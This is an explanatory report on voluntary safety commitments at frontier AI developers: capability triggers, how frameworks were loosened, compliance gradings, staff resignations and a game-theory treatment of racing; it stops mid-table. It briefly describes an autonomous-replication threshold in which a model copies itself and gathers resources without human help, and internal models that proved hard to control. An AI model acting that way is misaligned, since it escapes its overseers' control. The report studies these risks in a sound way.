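# Commercial Pressure, Safety Commitments and Verifiable Triggers at Frontier AI Developers

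## What developers have promised and how a promise is tied to a trigger

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also train large models. Since 2023 these companies have made voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law required. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and, in some cases, to delay a release or stop training.

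A company that keeps such a promise can lose customers and revenue while its rivals continue as before. The protection the promise gives therefore depends a good deal on its wording, and above all on whether it contains a trigger. A trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a stated action such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a pause.

### From general pledges to thresholds

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. They also promised to share information about risks, secure unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released.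 The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

None of the eight commitments had a trigger. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model, or even whether senior managers had to see those results first. A company could find that its new model gave real help with a biological weapon, report this, release the model anyway and still comply with the wording of all eight.

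Two months later, Anthropic (2023) added the missing trigger in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safety rules for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

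OpenAI (2023) followed in December with the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) compares the three. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop one further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a framework requires more safeguards, and called them "Critical Capability Levels". At first it did not specify which safeguards each level required, and reserved the right to decide case by case.

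Later the same month, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold had been breached, but they did not settle who would do this, and each company still chose its own thresholds.

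Several companies published safety frameworks just in time for the Paris summit. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the summit, lists frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

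The early frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the first version, and version 3.0, announced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed the original commitment to pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a second version with new thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, where some formerly voluntary practices are becoming mandatory. OpenAI then announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level in any category. Four weeks later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning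 run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward).

| Date | Document | What obliges a company to act |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Nothing beyond testing, security and reporting |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Warning signs of the next safety level |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta version | Risk above medium (release) or above high (development) |
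| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Critical Capability Levels |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, with the UK and Republic of Korea governments | Thresholds of each company's own choosing |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Capability thresholds with matching safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | High capability (release) or Critical capability (development) |
| February 2026 | *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0 | Original commitment to pause removed |
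| September 2026 | OpenAI on Astra | Critical threshold met for the first time |

### The parts of an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. Anthropic's 2023 rule on autonomous replication is easy to analyze because the company wrote down most of its parts.

The condition was early signs that a model could copy itself and gather the resources to survive in the real world without human help. Anthropic would test for this with a list of tasks and set the trigger at a 50% overall success rate. It would test its models every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set the trigger well short of real danger, with a margin equal to a sixfold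 increase in effective compute. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, it will have at most four times the effective compute by the next. The level that worries Anthropic is at six times, so effective compute can grow by a further factor of 1.5 while training continues and the results come in. The margin is sufficient only if testers bring out most of what the model can do, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on a model's abilities.

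The required action depended on whether the security measures for the next level already existed. If they did, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before resuming; if the danger was close, it would keep training paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and convene its chief executive and head of security to consider deleting them.

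Anthropic itself decided whether the condition had arisen. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body of the company. The board had to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI's 2025 arrangement also keeps the decision inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee provides oversight.

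The promises are weakest on what happens when a developer breaks them. Anthropic's officer had to report shortcomings to the board, and the company planned a channel for staff to report non-compliance anonymously. The policy's procedural commitments set no penalty and gave no outside body the power to impose one.

Many proposals add an escape clause that lets a developer relax its commitment, usually because rivals have not matched it. The Carnegie Endowment essay suggests one for when a developer outside the scheme comes close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's 2023 version was much narrower, allowing a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose reckless development threatened imminent global catastrophe. The company also refused to lower its own standards merely because other companies' models were already dangerous.

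### The same promise with a vague and a verifiable trigger

Under Anthropic's policy, a model could also reach the same safety level if its release would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe. Experts could disagree in good faith about whether a model meets that criterion, whereas they could dispute a 50% success rate only by questioning how someone ran or scored the tasks.

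A number is not enough, though. A trigger is verifiable when an outside party can establish that it has occurred without relying on the developer's word, and in 2023 Anthropic was both running the tests and reporting the score. An invented promise about biological weapons shows how much has to change. In its vague form it might read:

> If our model could give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, we will put appropriate safeguards in place before release.

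In a verifiable form:

> Before release, an outside institute will give the model to volunteers with a college education and no laboratory training. It will ask them to complete a published list of harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a weapon. If more than 10% of the volunteers complete the list, we will not release the model until the institute has spent 100 hours trying to get the same help past our safeguards and has failed. The institute will publish its findings whatever they are.

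The volunteers' education and the 10% come from the Carnegie Endowment essay, which describes a hypothetical attacker with perhaps $50,000, six months and no relevant expertise. According to the essay, trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tests probably cannot guide a novice through the hard work, but a good score proves little either way. Such tests therefore make it much easier for a company to show that its model is far from a threshold than for anyone to show that the model has crossed one.

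Some developers prefer looser wording on principle. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, argues that qualitative thresholds give "important flexibility" while the science of risk assessment is young. That is a fair point about the tests of 2025, and the formal case for triggers has to show that the assurance outsiders gain is worth the lost flexibility. Precise thresholds can also come with a weak obligation. xAI says it "may utilize" its quantitative thresholds, so an outsider could verify that a model had crossed one and still have no promise to hold the company to.

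### How a commitment weakens

A company breaks a commitment when it acts against it without having withdrawn or changed it, but a breach can be hard to establish. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the agreed access. Whether that was a breach or a delay depends on which models the promise covered and when the access was due.

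The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit as their deadline, and not all signatories met it. Ten months after the summit, METR's December 2025 list included ten of the sixteen original signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were not on it.

Rewriting a commitment is more visible, though its effect can be hard to judge. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's second framework as a retreat because the company had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with safeguards, or even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change on high risk is smaller than it sounds, because the old "medium" was a score after safeguards, while the new "High" describes what a model can do before them. A very capable model with strong safeguards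 could pass under either version. OpenAI did give up a named grade for the risk that remains after safeguards, which must now "sufficiently minimize" it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* otherwise finds the new structure more sensible, but objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The clause on rivals loosens OpenAI's commitment. It is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

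A company can also reinterpret its terms without changing their wording. Under OpenAI's framework, a test score is only an "indicative threshold", and the decision that a model has crossed the actual threshold "reflects holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Such judgement is sometimes right, since tests can give wrong results, but an outsider who sees only the final decision cannot tell whether the company corrected for a bad test or interpreted a good one to suit itself. Anthropic's 2023 procedure handled this somewhat better because the company could overrule a test as too cautious only by changing the published policy before training resumed.

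### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

Commercial pressure is a reasonable first guess when a company weakens a promise. Even the Carnegie Endowment essay, which argues for if-then commitments, warned that voluntary ones would not in the long run stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". There are other possible causes. The company may have learned that a rule was burdensome and gave little protection, its tests may have been too poor to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, or governments may have stopped asking for restraint. These causes can act together. Wildeford recounts that Google cited both competition and a complex geopolitical landscape when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

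The date of a change relative to a release is usually public. A company that relaxes a threshold weeks before launching a model that would have crossed it should explain why. Yet companies also learn most about a threshold as a model approaches it, so honest revisions will cluster around the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported, for example, that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026 after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

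The timing of the revision looks bad, but OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, by Constantin's account. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The direction of a change therefore matters as much as its date. A developer that is learning should tighten some rules while loosening others, so a series of changes is much harder to explain as learning if they all make the next release easier.

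Stated reasons are weaker evidence, because almost every company that rewrites a framework cites lessons learned, as Anthropic did in both 2024 and 2026. Specific reasons are more useful. One of the four reasons OpenAI gave in 2025 was that it now released models more often and so needed automated tests that could keep up. That is partly a point about method, but OpenAI chose its own release schedule, and that choice was commercial. Sometimes the parties disagree about what changed, and there is little point in asking about the motive until that is settled. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains.

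Internal documents could do much to settle whether poor measurement or commercial pressure was the cause, and the frameworks show which documents to request. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a forecast of a model's capabilities before each training run and a quarterly report to the board. OpenAI promised to record its advisory group's decisions and reasoning. If staff were complaining about a test long before any forecast showed a model failing it, poor measurement is the more likely cause. If the complaints began after such a forecast, or if the drafts mention a rival's launch date, commercial pressure is more likely. Outsiders rarely see these documents, so the evidence would mostly have to come from leaks, lawsuits or regulators with a right to inspect.

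Comparing companies requires no inside access. If a test is simply bad, developers that use it should abandon it whatever their finances. If politics is the cause, companies under the same government should shift at about the same time, including those with little to gain commercially. If commercial pressure is the cause, the companies with the most revenue or investment at stake should move first and furthest. But there are few companies to compare, and they copy one another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had taken a reporting practice from Anthropic and some of its criteria from Meta. OpenAI added its clause on rivals that same year, and by April 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When two companies make similar changes a year apart, both may have responded to the same pressure, or the second may have copied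 the first.

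## How well companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The White House commitments have the longest record, and they allow comparison between companies because sixteen firms eventually signed much the same text. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, based on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The scores don't reflect the changes that several of the companies have since made to both their policies and their models.

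### The White House commitments to the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, quoting a source each time, and the whole group then settled the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, which is only moderately reassuring because two people scoring at random would agree on about half. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which ask companies, for example, to commit "generally" to protecting children.

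The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Extra time probably does not explain the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months before the cutoff. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business practices. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the Forum's members are all the July signatories except Inflection, which scored 36.7%. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of being a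 large developer with a lot of published material.

Scores on individual promises varied much more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-team all the risk areas named in the commitments | 2 |
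| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Of the eight commitments, companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can trace their origin. The average score was 92.2%, but companies without models that generate sound or images received full marks automatically. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

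The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and eleven companies met none. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. A company may also reasonably prefer not to describe its security. Neither reason does much to excuse Meta's score of zero, because Meta is a large developer and three of its competitors found something they could safely publish.

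Companies averaged 34.4% on the third-party reporting commitment, which covers rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these zeros, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. A zero here is therefore better evidence that a company had done nothing than a zero on weight security is.

### Grading the frameworks

The safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit are more detailed than the White House commitments, and graders have mostly assessed what they promise rather than whether companies keep to them. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later. By METR's count, eight of the twenty still had not published a framework in December 2025.

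*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers did the study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100%, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

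Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and some of the methods it requires may not yet exist for AI. Even so, a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

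A strict framework would do well by this method even if the company ignored it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring what companies do. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organized it under 37 indicators in six domains. Besides frameworks, the index covers testing, current harms and the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts chose their own weights for the indicators and gave letter grades in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the results.

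Five companies appear in both gradings:

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and xAI from a D, while Meta had risen from a D. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D-.

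The two gradings rank Meta and Google DeepMind in different orders. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit threat scenarios and mark Google DeepMind down for phrasing that leaves it discretion, but a gap of one percentage point is weak evidence of a real difference. They graded Anthropic's policy when it still included the commitment to pause, whereas the institute's experts graded it after Anthropic had removed that commitment. Those experts still gave Anthropic their best framework grade, even though one of them wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Much of what graders reward is detail, which a company can add while withdrawing its most demanding promise.

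The overall grades also include indicators that don't measure compliance. A company that kept every promise could still lose marks for not answering the institute's own survey and for not endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

### Promises that change between gradings

A company can comply fully with its current framework because it has deleted the commitments it would have broken. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

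That figure excludes new commitments. Zhu counted 173 of them, 57 in Meta's 2026 revision alone, and including them lowers the share of changes that weakened commitments to just under half. So developers have been loosening old commitments while adding new ones. The count doesn't measure whether the new commitments protect people as well as what was lost.

The companies explained eight of the revisions. A reader relying on those explanations could not fully identify 64% of the material changes in those eight, and for 30% of the material changes the explanations gave no indication. Readers could not fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

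Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rates of 2020–2024. It later replaced this benchmark with a comparison to "historical rates" and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" the capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Its 2025 framework kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not include this one.

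Zhu's percentages are less certain than they look. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which makes the 64% considerably less certain. Their coding matched Zhu's much more closely on the direction of change. In a sample of fifty commitments, the share coded as weakening was 77% and 78% for two other Claude models, compared with 85% for Zhu.

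### What a company's publications can show

Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, partly for fairness, since this gives each company control over its own score. A zero may therefore mean that a company did not do what it had committed to, or that it did so without disclosing it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were complying.

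Assessments can also overstate how well companies keep their commitments. A company can describe a practice it does not follow, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

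These errors probably favour large companies. A developer with hundreds of researchers and a policy department publishes far more than a small one, and some of that material will match almost any indicator. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and model cards (the reports that developers publish with a model) from their second round of grading partly for this reason. Candour can also count against a company. Only OpenAI told the institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers criticized the delay, although competitors that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse.

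Independent audits would reduce both kinds of error, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and no standard audit exists. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the whole arrangement as self-referential, but also notes that several developers have delayed or restricted models because of their own evaluations.

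### Lapses at named companies

Particular cases avoid some of these problems, because anyone can compare the wording of a promise with the date of a release.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to users of its app within days, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised a report for all new significant public releases within their scope. It told the news site TechCrunch that the launch was "experimental" and that documentation would come with general availability. The commitment had no exception for experimental releases, so on a plain reading the report was about three weeks late. The delay left outsiders with no account of the model's risks while the public was first using it.

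xAI's lapse was longer. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The card appeared in August. That same month xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version that no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices.

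The draft also committed xAI to having outsiders test the safeguards, while the final version says only that xAI "may" give them unredacted documents. Zhu found that 17 of the 34 material changes in this revision weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and that xAI published no explanation for any of them. xAI could reply that a draft is not yet a promise. That would be a better defense of the changed thresholds than of the missing card, since xAI had presented the draft as its answer to the Seoul deadline.

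The evidence on testing time suggests that OpenAI has lowered its standards, but does not clearly show that it broke a commitment. The Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given days to assess models, compared with months in the past. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

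OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its process more efficient. No commitment had set a minimum testing period. Automation can replace some routine work, but it is less likely to replace the weeks testers spend finding dangers that nobody had thought to write a test for.

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes OpenAI's promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise is less exact than the 20% figure makes it seem, and so harder to check. Because the baseline was fixed, the promised amount would become a shrinking share of OpenAI's total computing power as that total grew. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could have provided little in the first year and caught up later.

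In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the work of its new Superalignment team. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after making the commitment.

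This does not prove a breach, because the period runs to July 2027 and OpenAI could have used the computing power for alignment research elsewhere in the company. Only its internal allocation records could show whether it did. But the team OpenAI created for this work did not get what it asked for, and Leike's public statement supports the anonymous accounts on this point.

### Insider testimony in autumn 2026

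Staff can see allocation records, drafts and test schedules that outsiders cannot, and several spoke out in the autumn of 2026. Most of what they said was about the companies' general conduct, which is harder to compare with a written promise.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk. His estimate makes Coxon's alarm about the future harder to dismiss as eccentric, but it does not show that Anthropic has broken a commitment. A company could follow its framework fully and still run a risk that Coxon finds unacceptable.

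David Robinson, who led the writing of the OpenAI safety reports that most outside scoring depends on, had also left by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he described the company's culture as "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's response are both too general to check. His position gives his criticism weight, but examples of findings that a report left out or softened would give it much more.

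The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

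If Korbak's account is right, the case bears directly on promises of outside testing, because evaluators depend on staff who will tell them where to look. By OpenAI's account, the company was enforcing the kind of confidentiality rule that most employers have. The messages at issue and the investigation's findings would help show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's is, its remaining staff may become more guarded with evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that open disagreement about safety had already suffered.

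Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult to control in internal tests. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

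A release commitment is supposed to make a developer withhold a model that its staff consider unsafe, so these fears alone do not show that a company broke its promise. They matter more for internal use, because a developer can use a model in its own research long before releasing it to the public. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies still do not examine the risks of internal use enough.

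People who resign or talk to reporters are not a representative sample of staff, and neither are those who stay silent, many of whom own shares in the company. The companies have an interest in defending their conduct when they reply. Specific testimony like Korbak's is more useful than general alarm because someone with access to the records could confirm or refute it.

### Whether cheap promises fare better than costly ones

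A company under commercial pressure would keep the promises that are easy to keep and neglect those that take time or money or require it to give up secrecy. Some of the White House results fit this pattern well. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, and all sixteen earned the point for participating in a forum by joining a consortium run by a US government institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give that institute direct access to their models.

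The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that none of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model under review. Such trials are slow and expensive.

On 16 of their 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the top score to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to act on what they write, so they can more easily make ambitious promises.

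According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the institute's reviewers, asserts in a comment it published that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The revisions allow developers to continue in circumstances where they once promised to stop, but they do not establish that developers plan to release demonstrably unsafe systems. Some developers did accept delays in 2026.

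However, cost explains less than these examples suggest. Helping citizens understand AI is cheap, but there was no public evidence that any company had done it. Internal audit and a named risk officer cost almost nothing compared with a training run, yet most frameworks provide for neither. Labelling synthetic images takes substantial engineering work, and companies did it well. Six of the eight companies that make image-generating models sit on the steering committee of the body that sets the labelling standard, so they had their own reasons to want it to succeed.

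A company's self-interest seems to be at least as good a predictor of whether it keeps a commitment as the expense is. Companies publish their models' capabilities because customers want to know about them, and they label images partly because they helped write the standard. An internal auditor with real independence is cheap to employ but can hold up a launch, so the salary is a poor measure of how much the commitment burdens the company.

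None of the graders recorded how much of a burden each promise would be to keep, and sorting promises by burden after seeing the scores makes it too easy to find the expected pattern. In a fairer test, someone would estimate the burden beforehand, including lost sales and delay, and then compare promises within the same company. The test would also need evidence from audits, because companies often have the best reasons not to publicly discuss the most burdensome promises, such as securing model weights or holding back a model.

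## How competition weakens a commitment made alone

A company may drop a safeguard that its managers think is worth the cost, because that cost depends partly on what rivals do. Economists study such situations as games, in which each player's result depends on everyone's choices, and a game with two companies is enough to show the problem.

### Two companies and one costly promise

Suppose two companies have each promised to finish a slow safety test before releasing a new model. If both keep the promise, each earns 10. If only one breaks it, that company reaches the market first and earns 14, while the other earns 3. If both break it, each earns 6. The table gives one company's earnings, first without a penalty for breaking the promise and then with a penalty of 5.

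| Company's choice | Rival keeps, no penalty | Rival breaks, no penalty | Rival keeps, penalty of 5 | Rival breaks, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Break the promise | 14 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

Without a penalty, a company that expects its rival to keep the promise earns 14 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If it expects its rival to break the promise, it earns 6 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. Each company earns more by breaking the promise whatever its rival does, so both break it and earn 6, less than the 10 each would earn if both kept it. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or wrong about the danger.

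With the penalty, each company earns more by keeping the promise, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep it and earn 10, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 4 has this effect if it is certain. If someone has to catch the breach first, a penalty of 5 deters it only when the chance of detection is above 80%, while a penalty of 20 deters it when the chance is above 20%. Some promises are much harder to police than others. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to computing power.

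The rival could also impose the penalty. Suppose the companies face the same choice every year, and each will abandon the promise for good once the other has broken it. A company that breaks it gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. It does better to keep the promise if it values a dollar earned next year at more than 50 cents today. If the rival takes two years to notice the breach, that threshold rises to about 71 cents. Retaliation also deters only companies that expect the competition to continue, so a developer that expects the first company with very powerful AI to win permanently has much less to fear from it.

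OpenAI argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by the company's leaders. The post, *People must remain in control of the future*, therefore proposes shared standards.

### The race to the precipice

The payoffs in the two-company example are assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the temptation to cut safety from the structure of a race to build the first transformative AI.

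Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

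If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it also accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity lowers safety, while a higher µ raises it because skill then matters more relative to corner-cutting.

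With µ set to 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
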